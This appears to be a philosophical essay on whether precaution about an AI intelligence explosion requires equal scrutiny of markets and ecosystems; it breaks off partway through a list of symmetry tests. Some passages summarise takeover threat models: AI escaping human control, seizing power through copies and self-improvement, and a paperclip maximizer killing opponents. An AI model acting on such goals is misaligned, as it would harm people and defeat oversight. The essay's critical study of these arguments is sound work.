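# Does Precaution About Speculative AI Risks Require Equal Scrutiny of Existing Complex Systems?

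## The question and the terms it depends on

Under the precautionary principle, people may, or must, act against a serious threat before scientists have established its causes. The principle developed in environmental policy, and some people now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI). They support slowing AI research because AI systems may one day take over that research and improve faster than anyone can control, although nobody can measure how likely this is. A critic may ask why they do not treat electronic financial markets or ocean ecosystems the same way, since nobody fully understands those either and both can fail suddenly.

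Some people who find the comparison between AI and existing complex systems fair will conclude that markets and ecosystems deserve much more scrutiny than they get. Others will conclude that worry about AI is overdone, since most people live with markets and oceans without calling for emergency measures. The parity argument is that anyone who takes precautions against speculative AI risk must scrutinise existing complex systems by the same standard. Its premises need their own defence, but nobody can judge them before settling what "speculative", "scrutinise" and "the same standard" mean.

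### Speculative risks and complex systems

A speculative risk is a possible harm that has never occurred, where the case for it comes mainly from theory, models or indirect evidence. Nuclear winter, a long global cooling after a nuclear war, is an example because the case for it rests largely on climate models. The term describes the evidence for a risk, not how likely or severe the harm is.

A complex system consists of many interacting parts whose joint behaviour can change abruptly and is hard to predict from the parts. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings*, a review of hazards that regulators recognised too late, lists feedback loops, thresholds and synergisms among the features that make such systems hard to study one cause at a time. In a feedback loop, the result of a process becomes an input to it. A threshold is a point beyond which a small further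 change has a large effect. Synergism means that two causes together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. Gee and Greenberg report in *Asbestos*, a chapter of the same review, that asbestos alone multiplied a worker's risk of lung cancer by 5 and smoking alone by 10. The two together multiplied it by more than 50, whereas adding the separate results would have given about 15.

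An electronic market fits the definition because traders and trading programs react to price changes that other traders and programs have just caused. An ocean ecosystem fits it because species eat one another and compete for food. Share prices have crashed many times and fish stocks have collapsed, so these harms are not speculative, but a failure far worse than any on record, such as a lasting worldwide breakdown of payments, would be. Anyone comparing markets or oceans with AI therefore has to specify which failure they mean.

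### The intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so this machine could design better machines, those could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Good claimed in his opening sentence that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

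Present-day writers set a lower bar for starting the loop, requiring only that AI systems can do the work of AI researchers. They describe an intelligence explosion as a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI research, producing ever faster growth in AI capability. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, describes the result as years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Progress could speed up this much because AI systems can be copied. Only thousands of people now work on the most advanced AI systems, but a company that had automated their work could run many copies of the same system at once. The copies would add the equivalent of millions more workers and help to build the systems that replace them.

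The paper's signatories include Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, and senior figures from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. The Greek outlet InfoCom (2026) reports in *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* that they acknowledge that limits on computing hardware, tasks that resist automation and diminishing returns to research could slow the loop behind the explosion or prevent it. The explosion is therefore a speculative risk even for people who take it seriously.

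### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

The word "risk" in "speculative risk" has its everyday meaning of a possible harm. Decision theorists use it more narrowly, for one of three states of knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* describes these states as follows, and the European Environment Agency provides examples with dates.

- **Risk:** people know the possible outcomes and can assign probabilities to them. Asbestos has belonged here since about 1965, when doctors knew which diseases it caused and had measured how often.
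- **Uncertainty:** people know the possible outcomes, at least roughly, but can give no precise probabilities. Since 1969 scientists have known that antibiotics in animal feed might produce resistance to those drugs in humans, without knowing how probable this was.
- **Ignorance:** people do not know all the possible outcomes. Before 1974 damage to the ozone layer was not on anyone's list of what chlorofluorocarbons, the gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, might do. Nobody could assign a probability to an outcome that nobody had thought of.

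A hazard can move from one state of knowledge to another, and different effects of one substance can be in different states at the same time. According to the European Environment Agency, mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen, was still an unforeseen effect of asbestos before 1959, although doctors had by then known for decades that the dust scarred workers' lungs. It therefore makes little sense to classify "markets" or "AI" as a whole under risk or uncertainty. Past data can give a rough probability for an ordinary fall in share prices, but not for a new kind of collapse.

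The intelligence explosion is best described as a case of uncertainty, because its possible outcomes can be roughly listed but have no agreed probabilities. InfoCom reports that the signatories sort its dangers into three groups: capabilities that grow faster than society can adapt, AI systems that escape human control, and a company or state that turns a small lead into decisive power. If that list is incomplete, the case is also partly one of ignorance. The same is true of an ecosystem whose species biologists have not finished counting, so a lack of probabilities does not by itself set AI apart.

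### Two formulations of the precautionary principle

The precautionary principle arose from dissatisfaction with how governments had handled earlier hazards. Regulators had often disregarded a possible harm because no one had proved the causal link, and the proof then came too late to prevent the damage. The principle made its first major appearance in an international treaty in 1987, when North Sea countries adopted a version of it for pollutants because they feared for their fisheries (Turner and Hartzell 2004, *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*).

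Two later formulations dominate the debate. The earlier one is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, which governments agreed on at a conference in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Under this principle, when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, states may not cite a "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures to protect the environment.

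The other comes from 32 treaty negotiators, activists, scholars and scientists who met in January 1998 at the Wingspread conference centre in the United States. They stated, in the Science and Environmental Health Network's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), that people should take precautions against any activity that threatens the environment or human health, without waiting for scientists to establish every link between cause and effect. They added that the proponent of an activity, rather than the public, should bear the burden of proof, and that those who apply the principle must examine all the alternatives, including doing nothing.

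The Wingspread text is much stronger than the Rio text, which rules out only one excuse for inaction. Turner and Hartzell point out that someone can continue a risky activity, take no precautions and still fully comply with the Rio text, as long as they don't cite scientific uncertainty as their reason. They could cite cost instead. The Wingspread text requires action whenever there is a threat of harm, even if the harm is not serious or irreversible, and it does not require the measures to be cost-effective. Critics call weak versions of the principle trivial and strong versions self-defeating.

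Both texts concern the environment, and Wingspread also covers human health, so applying them to AI extends their scope. That extension has some support. The Wingspread participants called for a precautionary approach to "all human endeavors", and the philosopher Munthe's *Precautionary Principle* (2020) lists AI among the technologies to which ethicists have applied the idea.

The answer depends largely on how strong a form of precaution the person in the opening example has in mind. If they hold only that governments may not dismiss warnings about AI for lack of proof, then to be consistent they need only hold the same for warnings about markets or oceans. But if they hold that AI companies must prove their research harmless before continuing it, a critic can ask whether stock exchanges and fishing fleets should have to do the same, and few people would readily say yes.

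### Harm, knowledge and precaution

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same structure in the many wordings of the precautionary principle. Each has a harm condition, which specifies the damage; a knowledge condition, which specifies how much people must know about the link between the activity and the damage; and a precaution that is recommended when both conditions hold. Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls this structure a "tripod" and treats its parts as adjustable, so that each way of filling them in produces a different version of the principle. In one of his examples, an activity should stop if it might lead to irreversible harm. In another, some scientific evidence of irreversible harm is a reason to replace the activity with a feasible alternative. The harm is the same in both, but the first requires much less knowledge and its precaution is much harsher.

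The knowledge condition causes the most trouble. Turner and Hartzell describe a threshold problem: if the slightest indication of harm is enough, every activity counts as a threat, but if the condition requires a great deal of evidence, the principle no longer applies to the scientifically uncertain cases it was meant for.

Asbestos shows how the parts fit together. In 1898 Lucy Deane, a British factory inspector, reported injuries to the lungs of asbestos workers, and a medical inspector who put the dust under a microscope found sharp, glass-like particles. A London doctor, Montague Murray, told a government inquiry in 1906 about a patient of 33 who had worked in the dustiest part of an asbestos factory. Ten people had been working in that room when the man started there, and by his account he was the only one still alive. In the same year a French inspector reported some 50 deaths among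 women in asbestos textile work. With these facts, the structure reads as follows:

- **Harm condition:** the activity may cause fatal lung disease in the people who do the work.
- **Knowledge condition:** competent observers have linked the dust to illness and death, though nobody has established how the dust does its damage, how much of it is dangerous or what share of workers fall ill.
- **Recommended precaution:** employers must control the dust, for example with exhaust ventilation.

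On this version, the case for dust control was complete by 1906. British officials in effect applied a stricter knowledge condition. They investigated in 1912 and 1917 but found too little evidence for further action. They introduced regulations only in 1931, after a government study had found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years.

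The asbestos case is a strong argument against waiting for complete proof, but it supports precaution about AI less than it seems to. Asbestos was never a speculative risk in the sense above, because workers had already fallen ill and died by 1906. The case shows the danger of ignoring reports of a harm that has already begun. Whether a harm that has had no victims so far deserves the same response is a separate question.

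The three parts also clarify the phrase "the same standard". Two people apply the same standard if they use the same harm condition and the same knowledge condition. Someone who accepts theoretical arguments and indirect evidence as sufficient for AI, but requires documented losses before looking into a market, has changed the knowledge condition. They may have a reason for the change, but they need to give it.

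### Scrutiny and precautionary measures

Scrutiny is effort to find out whether and how a system could cause serious harm. A precautionary measure is an action that restricts, delays or changes something to prevent possible harm. People debating precaution often conflate the two, but the parity argument concerns only scrutiny.

In the history of asbestos, the failure of scrutiny came first. Nobody checked what Murray's patient said about his dead colleagues or examined the surviving workers at his factory, although Deane had already suggested what kind of mortality statistics would help. Gee and Greenberg judge that long-term surveys of workers' health and dust exposure were possible at the time and would have strengthened the case for tighter controls. Such surveys would have restricted no one, whereas the dust rules of 1931 and the bans of the late 1990s were measures that imposed costs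 on manufacturers and users.

The paper on automated AI research proposes both scrutiny and measures. The forms of scrutiny InfoCom lists include auditors inside the leading companies and compulsory reports on matters such as the share of research that AI systems carry out. The measures it lists include limits on how fast capabilities may grow and a power to halt high-stakes experiments. A person could support the auditors and oppose the limits.

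Munthe similarly separates the question of how much people need to know before a decision is justifiable from the question of which mixtures of danger and benefit are acceptable given what they know. He also shows that the two are hard to keep separate in practice, because decision-makers can always delay a decision to learn more, and the delay restricts the activity while it lasts. A pause in AI research to give safety researchers time, for example, would be intended as scrutiny but would also act as a precautionary measure.

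Precautionary measures also differ in kind. Turner and Hartzell distinguish abstaining from an activity, making the harm less likely, reducing its size, and arranging in advance to repair the damage. Not all of these are available in every case. A company can abstain from training a new AI model, but a government cannot remove an ocean, and permanently closing the financial markets would itself be a catastrophe. Equal scrutiny of AI, markets and oceans therefore does not require equal restrictions, because scrutiny may reveal different dangers, and the same restriction may have minor drawbacks in one case and disastrous ones in another.

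Existing practice does not scrutinize old and new systems equally. Principle 17 of the Rio Declaration calls for environmental impact assessment, but only for "proposed activities", which excludes a trading system or a fishery that has operated for years. This limit is not inherent in the idea of precaution. Munthe notes that the precautionary principle can apply to keeping things as they are as well as to changing them.

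### The source of a harm and the thing harmed

A complex system can enter the argument as the source of a harm or as the thing harmed. Turner and Hartzell ask whom or what a precaution is supposed to protect, and observe that different answers produce different principles, which can conflict. For example, a measure that protects human health may damage the environment.

The insurance market Lloyd's of London nearly collapsed in the early 1990s under pollution claims from the United States, many of them for asbestos. In this case a financial institution was harmed, and the source was a mineral dust in factories and buildings. American and Canadian insurers had seen enough by 1918 to refuse cover to asbestos workers, but insurers later forgot this caution. In an ordinary financial crisis, the market is instead the source of the harm, which falls on people who lose their savings or their jobs.

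Oceans appear mostly as the thing harmed, as the North Sea did in 1987. They become a source of harm indirectly, when the loss of a fish stock deprives people of food and income. This affects what it could mean to treat oceans "the same way" as AI. Under the Wingspread text, the proponents of an activity bear the burden of proof. AI research and electronic trading are activities with proponents, but an ocean ecosystem is not. The proper counterpart to AI research is whatever people do to the ocean, such as fishing it or discharging waste into it. Protecting an ecosystem from those activities is already a form of precaution on its behalf, whereas precaution about AI is meant to protect people from the thing under study.

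## The argument that consistency requires equal scrutiny

The parity argument has three premises and a conclusion.

1. A plausible mechanism for catastrophe justifies precaution even if nobody can measure its probability.
2. Existing complex systems, such as financial markets and overfished seas, also have plausible mechanisms for catastrophe.
3. People must treat like cases alike.
4. So anyone who takes precautions against speculative AI risk must scrutinise existing complex systems by the same standard.

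No single writer defends the whole argument. Its parts come from separate debates, and a writer who supplies one premise may well reject another.

### Support for the premises

Many people who worry about AI accept something like the first premise. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio (2024) writes that if the world's governments and companies coordinated perfectly, people could "just" apply the precautionary principle and avoid every experiment with a "non-trivial risk" of creating uncontrolled artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of mental work as well as a person. Which risks count as "non-trivial" here is a matter of judgement rather than measurement.

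*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) bases its case for caution on the severity of extinction, which is permanent and affects everyone, unlike the side effects of a new drug. It recommends developing AI slowly until existential risk, the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent loss, falls to a negligible level such as 0.001% per century. The philosopher Huw Price argues similarly in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the larger a potential disaster is, the less evidence people should need before taking it seriously.

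*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a related result with an economic model. A benevolent planner can have faster economic growth after AI systems take over, but only by accepting some chance of human extinction. Under a wide range of assumptions, the planner would give up a great deal to reduce that chance, even when it is low. Because the model requires a probability as an input, it supports precaution against a small risk better than it supports the first premise, which concerns precaution against a risk of unknown size.

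In support of the second premise, an article that the IMF (2020) published during the COVID-19 pandemic describes political, economic and financial orders as increasingly fragile, and all as dependent on a natural environment close to its limits. It predicts massive disruptions this century that may threaten society's existence. Manheim's *The Fragile World Hypothesis* explains how such fragility could build up until civilisation collapses.

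Few people dispute the third premise in general terms. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, which concerns the risk that a particle collider could destroy the Earth, calls comparisons indispensable for exposing inconsistent risk policy. Risk limits of one in a million were already widely used, for instance in guidelines on nuclear waste, and the paper argues for stricter limits when the whole world is at stake. It concedes that stricter limits might delay or rule out some interesting experiments.

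The premises are not quite enough to establish the conclusion. If the first premise covers every plausible mechanism, it applies to markets and ecosystems, but it implies only that they deserve some precaution. To show that they deserve as much scrutiny as AI, a defender must add that their mechanisms are about as plausible as the one proposed for AI and that the outcomes would be about as bad. Most of the disagreement is about these two claims.

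People can accept the argument, treat it instead as a reason to worry less about AI, or identify a relevant difference between AI and existing complex systems.

### Accepting the conclusion

Cremer and Kemp (2021), in *Democratising Risk*, come close to accepting this argument. Both worked at university centres that study existential risk, and they criticise their own field for ranking AI above dangers such as climate change, about which scientists have far more data. They blame the way researchers look for a single hazard that could kill everybody, because it is easier to tell a complete story about a machine nobody has built when no data contradict it. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who ranks AI as the largest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years but calls the case for it "the most speculative case for a major risk" in his book.

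The ranking affects where money goes. By Cremer and Kemp's count, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on potential risks from AI, $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness, and $37 million for work on global catastrophic risks by December 2021. These figures cover a single donor and include some AI grants unrelated to extinction. They also leave out what governments spend on supervising banks or monitoring fish stocks, so they cannot show that the world scrutinises AI more than it does markets or oceans.

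Cremer and Kemp want researchers to ask how much an event would raise the overall chance of extinction, given how vulnerable and exposed societies are and how they would respond, rather than whether it could kill everyone by itself. One of their examples is a moderate volcanic eruption, which could not wipe out humanity directly but could do catastrophic damage if it hit critical infrastructure and the failures spread. A financial crash or the loss of a food source would count in the same way.

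They criticise Ord for recommending research into safe AGI when he could have recommended delaying or stopping its development. So although they want wider scrutiny, they are also open to harsher precautions against AI than many of the people they criticise.

Their proposal still needs a way to decide which possible dangers deserve attention. They suggest a plausibility threshold to avoid spending resources on fictional or highly improbable events, but they define a plausible pathway only as one consistent with background knowledge. An intelligence explosion probably meets that loose standard. A strict probability limit would not exclude many dangers either. Cremer and Kemp cite a best guess of up to 0.05% per century for human extinction from natural hazards, which is 50 times the level that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* treats as negligible.

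Manheim provides the mechanism that the parity argument needs. He proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, the systems people rely on will become so fragile that a shock large enough to cause complete collapse is almost certain to come. The basic reason is arithmetical. Suppose a system needs all of its N components, and component *i* fails independently of the others with probability F*ᵢ*. The system then fails with probability

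1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂) … (1 − F*ₙ*), with *n* = N.

If every component has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, a system with 10 components has a 9.6% chance of failing, and one with 100 components has a 63% chance.

Manheim writes that a family farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and draught animals, and could borrow from its neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may need satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and remote servers that control irrigation. A server failure affects many farms at once, and the people who could run the farm using paper records have retired. He thinks the danger in farming is probably not yet critical.

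Companies often do not know which components they share. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from the same factory, which the disaster had shut down. Companies also have too little incentive to fix the problem. A firm that fails can lose no more than its own value, and the rest of the economy bears any further damage, so the firm spends less on reliability than would be best for everyone.

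Fragility leads to a general collapse only if other conditions also hold. People must be unable to return to simpler technology. Failures must be rare enough that engineers keep building on a flawed system for years before it breaks. They must also spread from one system to another, or many systems must depend on the same part. Manheim admits that these claims are uncertain and that the hypothesis needs all of them to be true. He adds that it would be false if new technology in every critical field favoured robustness over efficiency, if growth made spare capacity cheap, or if engineers became good at foreseeing failures.

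The failures he documents are real, but the final collapse has never happened, so it is also a speculative risk. There is firmer evidence for the early steps of systemic collapse than for AI risk, but much less for the last step. The EA Forum's *Fragile world hypothesis/polycrises* links the idea to a "global polycrisis", in which crises in several world systems become causally entangled. Kemp also returned to the subject in *Systemic contributions to global catastrophic risk*, written with Arnscheidt, Beard and colleagues.

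Manheim's reasoning applies better to markets than to ecosystems. In an ecosystem, several species often fill the same role in different ways, so the system can survive losing one. Engineers tend to remove duplicates or keep a backup that is almost identical and fails for the same reason. Manheim thinks global markets are consolidating, despite the competition that might make them behave like ecosystems, and he cites the banks of 2007 as large firms that created risk for the whole system. He wants people to look for systemic fragility, reduce it where that is cheap, and invest in technologies that make systems more resilient, but he does not call for emergency measures. His proposals are mostly scrutiny, which is all the parity argument demands.

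### Reversing the argument

An argument proves too much if the same reasoning, applied to another case, leads to a conclusion that hardly anyone accepts. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, written for the research group AI Impacts, makes this objection to the standard argument that AI could end humanity. In outline, the standard argument is that AI systems more capable than any human will probably pursue goals, that those goals will probably be terrible for people, and that the systems will be able to get their way. Grace applies the same reasoning to corporations.

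1. Any given corporation is likely to be goal-directed. Goal-directed behaviour is economically valuable, and there are theoretical reasons to think that a system with some goals will come to pursue them more consistently.
2. The outcomes that superhuman corporations want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
   - Nobody knows how to specify human goals in a usable way, and goals that differ from them are likely to conflict with them badly, because control over everything helps with almost any goal.
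   - Harmful goals can be useful for a time. A corporation that cares only about revenue may make money for years before it has enough influence to damage society openly.
   - Even if people found acceptable goals, they have no known procedure for giving a corporation any specific goal.
3. If most such corporations have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad. A corporation might destroy humanity quickly, through powerful technology or an intelligence explosion of its own. Otherwise corporations might take control gradually, because their far greater intelligence lets them gather power and resources more easily than people can.

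A few parts of the AI argument, such as those about machine learning, do not apply to corporations, but Grace does not think they are essential. Corporations do things that no individual could do, and they seek power. Their goals do not match human goals, but they overlap enough that many people are glad corporations exist. Corporations cause real problems, yet few people expect them to end humanity. Grace infers that if the reasoning fails for corporations, it must be incomplete for AI as well.

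She anticipates the reply that corporations are different because they consist of people who can restrain them, or because they are not clever or coherent enough to be so dangerous. She accepts that this may be true, but then the argument about AI has to include these features, so that it applies to AI systems and not to corporations.

Grace guesses that enough of the open questions could turn out badly to make existential risk from AI "a reasonable concern", although she does not see how anyone could think catastrophe overwhelmingly likely. Her argument is therefore a good reply to someone who is nearly certain of disaster, but a weaker one to someone who takes precautions because disaster is plausible, since Grace agrees that it is.

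Grace's choice of corporations also makes the historical record look better than it might. *Governments pose larger risks than corporations*, a reply to her, points out that the American and Chinese governments are much more powerful than any company. Governments have built large stockpiles of nuclear weapons and have apparently come close to using them several times. They would not allow a company to keep such an arsenal, so corporations may have done less damage partly because governments restrained them. The reply leaves open whether the overall record of governments supports or undermines the AI argument.

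### Corporations and markets as superintelligences

Grace uses corporations to cast doubt on an argument about AI. Other writers had already claimed that corporations are the dangerous AI that people fear. Quiet Babylon's *The Singularity Already Happened; We Got Corporations* starts from a thought experiment in which people reward an AI by pressing a button whenever it answers correctly. Once the AI is powerful enough, it kills everyone and presses the button itself. The blog post compares this to companies seeking profit, which for a long time they could best make by improving customers' lives. But profit was always a separate goal, and companies may now find it easier to reshape politics and the planet to suit themselves. The post describes its own argument as hastily thrown together.

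The science fiction writer Ted Chiang made a similar comparison in a December 2017 essay. As Haggstrom (2018) summarizes it, Chiang reasons that superintelligent AI and capitalism both relentlessly pursue something that does not quite fit human well-being, but only capitalism is a real danger because only capitalism exists. Haggstrom calls this a non sequitur. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2018) illustrates the mistake with fusion power in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. Stars work much like the fusion power plants that engineers hope to build, but nobody would conclude that the power plants are impossible because stars are "the real" ones.

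Several commenters on Alexander's essay objected that Chiang was writing about capitalism and had not tried to show that AI is safe. If they are right, Chiang was closer to demanding that people who fear runaway machines apply the same fear to companies, and his essay does not reverse the parity argument.

Some people make the claim about markets instead of companies. Markets produce far more than the same people could without trade, the world economy grows exponentially, and market failures such as monopoly and pollution are hard to prevent. Nobody fully understands how a market works, since even making a pencil draws on the knowledge of many strangers. Yet humanity has lived with markets for centuries, which suggests that intelligence, growth, bad incentives and opacity together are not enough to make something a threat to human existence. But "intelligence" here means only the ability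 to produce goods and services. Traders share offers and prices, which carry much less information than the parts of a single mind share with each other.

AISafety.info uses three categories from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to make the comparison more exact. A speed superintelligence thinks much faster than people, a collective superintelligence combines many minds, and a quality superintelligence thinks better than people do. Corporations come closest to the collective kind. They can design every part of a smartphone because the work divides into pieces that one person can handle. But they cannot write an operating system in a minute, however many people they employ, and ten thousand average physicists probably could not have discovered general relativity in Einstein's place.

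Critics often add that talk of AI catastrophe draws attention away from existing harms. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) reconstruct this complaint as a formal argument and doubt its first premise, which includes the claim that such talk increases hype and investment in AI. They find no evidence that it does, and think it more likely that ChatGPT attracted the investment, which then led to more concern. Even if the talk did attract investment, some of that money could pay for work on present harms. Worry about AI and scrutiny of companies therefore need not compete, though a funder with a fixed budget would still have to choose between them.

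### Arbital's reply

Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, lists relevant differences in detail. It compares corporations with a "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI system whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

One difference between companies and AI systems is speed. Boeing can design a much better airliner than any of its engineers could alone, because thousands of people can work on different parts at once. But adding people does not make anyone think faster. If Microsoft had entered a team at Go in 2010, it could have found a very strong player, but the team would probably not have played much better than that player alone. An AI system could think and act before people or companies had time to react.

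AI systems also differ from corporations in how they can add thinking capacity. A corporation must hire more people, who then have to explain things to one another. An AI system could run more copies of itself that cooperate perfectly, or use more computing power to enlarge a single mind.

Corporations are also bad at modifying themselves. Most of their intelligence is in their employees' brains, which they cannot redesign. When they try to improve how they make decisions, they tend to produce bureaucracy. An AI system could change its own algorithms and use the improved version to make further changes. If it thought fast enough, a two-month lead over its nearest rival could become an enormous advantage.

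Finally, a corporation depends on its human members. Even a tobacco company, which does great harm to its customers, consists of people who would object to being killed in pursuit of its goals. Its directors worry about going to prison, and many of its staff care about things other than profit. Rivals, governments and voters outside the company think as fast as the people inside it and are just as intelligent.

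Arbital therefore treats it as a fallacy to infer that superintelligent AI would be no more dangerous than corporations. It also objects to calling corporations "the real danger" before anyone has shown that superintelligent AI is harmless or very unlikely.

These differences help to explain why corporations have not destroyed humanity, but they only partly meet Grace's demand. Adding them to the argument for AI risk narrows it from all goal-directed systems more capable than a human to those that think much faster than people, run in many coordinated copies, improve their own algorithms and can do without human members. Its defenders then have to show that such systems are likely.

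Copying is the easiest part to defend, since software can ordinarily be copied. It also weakens another of Grace's objections, that human power comes mostly from large societies rather than individual brilliance. The Manhattan Project occupied about a hundred thousand people for several years, and the arrival of the mathematician John von Neumann did not make that effort unnecessary. One slightly superhuman AI system would therefore not match a society, but a very large number of copies might. Grace accepts that total capability matters. She writes that AI systems that were together only slightly more capable than von Neumann probably could not take over the world, but that systems as capable as a million present-day civilisations probably could.

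The evidence for rapid self-modification is weaker. According to Arbital, the advantage depends on how much an AI system gains from each round of improvement. Grace replies that feedback loops run at very different speeds, and that technology already helps improve technology without causing an explosion. Someone who cites self-modification as the relevant difference is relying on an event whose likelihood is disputed.

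AI systems may also depend on people more than Arbital's comparison implies. Grace points out that people may refuse to give them legal rights, property, wages or positions of trust, and may prefer less capable tools that they understand. This protection would weaken under gradual disempowerment, in which people hand more and more economic and political functions to AI systems. Arbital also lists as a difference that the paperclip maximizer really wants to kill everyone who opposes it. That is true of the imaginary machine by definition, but the second step of Grace's reconstruction is supposed to establish whether real AI systems would have such goals.

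None of this settles the comparison with markets and ecosystems. Trading programs also act faster than people and can run in many copies, so speed and copying distinguish AI from corporations better than from electronic markets. Ecosystems have no goals, but the parity argument does not require them to have any, since fish stocks can collapse without anyone wanting them to. Someone who finds Grace's corporate version unconvincing would still need to answer the parity argument.

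### Differences that would defeat the argument

A difference between AI and existing complex systems justifies closer scrutiny of AI only if it affects how plausible or how bad a catastrophe is, or what people can usefully do about it, so novelty alone is not enough. At least one of the following would have to hold, and by a wide enough margin to justify the difference in treatment.

- Specificity: people can describe how AI would cause a catastrophe in enough detail to examine each step, while the warning about markets or ecosystems amounts to little more than the thought that something might go wrong. Sven Ove Hansson's tests for mere possibility arguments address this difference. Cremer and Kemp think the contrast often runs the other way, with better data on the familiar dangers.
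- Mechanism: AI has a route to catastrophe with no counterpart in existing systems. Rapid self-improvement is the main candidate. Speed and copying are weaker ones, because electronic markets share them to some extent.
- Track record: the long survival of markets and ecosystems is good evidence that they will not cause a catastrophe, and AI has no comparable history. This supports unequal scrutiny only if past conditions resemble present ones, which Manheim denies for systems that grow steadily more interconnected.
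- Severity: the worst outcome from AI is extinction or something equally permanent, while societies could recover from the worst that markets or ecosystems might do. If Manheim is right that fragile systems could bring down civilisation for good, the gap is smaller.
- Cost of acting: people can delay a technology before they depend on it more cheaply than they can restrict the systems that already feed and pay them. This justifies unequal precautionary measures much better than it justifies unequal scrutiny.

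## Telling a specific threat from a bare possibility

The parity argument faces the threshold problem that Turner and Hartzell describe. If every imaginable route to catastrophe justified precaution, the argument would be true but useless. It is useful in practice only if people can tell threats backed by specific reasons from those that are merely imaginable. The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a method for doing this during the debate over nanotechnology, the engineering of materials and devices at the scale of atoms and molecules. Critics feared that self-replicating machines might replace the human race, while enthusiasts expected tiny devices in the bloodstream to eradicate major diseases, and nobody knew whether engineers could build either.

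### Mere possibility arguments

Hansson (2005), in *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, calls an argument a "mere possibility argument" if it draws a conclusion only from the fact that an action may have certain consequences. Such arguments have two forms, where A is an action and B is a possible consequence.

- **Negative form:** A can lead to B. B should not happen. Therefore people should not do A.
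- **Positive form:** A can lead to B. B should happen. Therefore people should do A.

Suppose someone argues that people should stop developing nanotechnology because it could lead to a new means of mind control. Someone else could argue that they should continue because it could lead to a device that clears blocked arteries. The premises of both arguments may be true, so they are not enough to settle what to do.

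Evidence can sometimes distinguish a specific threat from a bare possibility. If someone warns a smoker that cigarettes can kill, the smoker may reply that newspapers have lately called eggs, meat and milk deadly too, and that nobody can give up everything. Adding that about half of all smokers die early because of smoking makes the warning much stronger, because it is now a claim about probability. Such figures usually do not exist for technologies that nobody has built.

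People can construct mere possibility arguments without limit, because the effects of an action branch in ways that nobody can follow. Almost anything a person does could set off a social conflict that ends in war, and so could doing nothing. Hansson would leave such background uncertainty out of most decisions unless there is a reason to find it more credible for one option than for another. He warns against considering only the possibilities that someone happens to have raised, and against picking those that suit an existing opinion. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?*, he adds that the selection is especially likely to be lopsided when resourceful or passionate people have mobilised on only one side. In a comparison of AI with stock exchanges, the dangers people have heard most about may therefore not be the ones with the best reasons behind them.

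Some mere possibility arguments are still decisive. In Hansson's example, a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, holds it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone tells him not to, because it might be loaded. Nobody has any reason to think it is, but he would be foolish to ignore the warning.

*Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) helps explain why with a similar example. A man looking for mislaid ammunition checks a revolver carefully, finds it empty and says he knows it is unloaded. If somebody then points it at his head and asks to pull the trigger, he can reasonably refuse. People cannot keep every doubt in mind, so they treat many uncertain beliefs as settled and reconsider them when an error would do much more harm than before.

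High stakes are only part of the explanation. The visitor also gains nothing by firing, so any chance of a bullet is reason enough to put the pistol down, and he does not need to estimate that chance. Hansson contrasts this with research on nanodevices that would carry drugs to a diseased organ. The devices might have severe toxic effects that doctors discover only after years of use, but they might also cure people whom existing treatments cannot. Precaution against AI is more like this medical case, since slower research could delay benefits.

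### Two symmetry tests

Hansson proposes two tests for mere possibility arguments, and both involve looking for a rival possibility. In the test of alternative effects, the rival is an opposite effect of the same action. The test runs as follows against a negative argument.

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore people should not do A.
4. However, A can also lead to another effect, B′, which is no less plausible than B.
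5. It is at least as urgent to bring about B′ as to prevent B.
6. Therefore people should do A.

B′ is "no less plausible" than B if it is at least as plausible, or if people cannot tell which is more plausible. People can apply the test without supplying probabilities, but they may not use it to dismiss evidence that B is more likely. Hansson also admits that the conclusion is sometimes too strong. If B′ and B are equally urgent, B′ cancels the case against A without creating a case for A.

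Hansson tries the test on insect-sized flying robots, which an army might use to attack. They could also gather intelligence, and war might become less likely if rival states could watch each other reliably. A critic could answer that terrorists might use the robots too, and a defender could reply that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson does not settle the dispute. He values the test because it makes both sides examine their assumptions, including the critic's assumption that better weapons make war more likely or more destructive.

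In the test of alternative causes, the rival is a harm that could occur without the action.

1. A can lead to B.
2. B should not happen.
3. Therefore people should not do A.
4. However, if people do not do A, some harm B′ is no less plausible than B would be if they did.
5. It is at least as urgent to prevent B′ as to prevent B.
6. Therefore people should do A.

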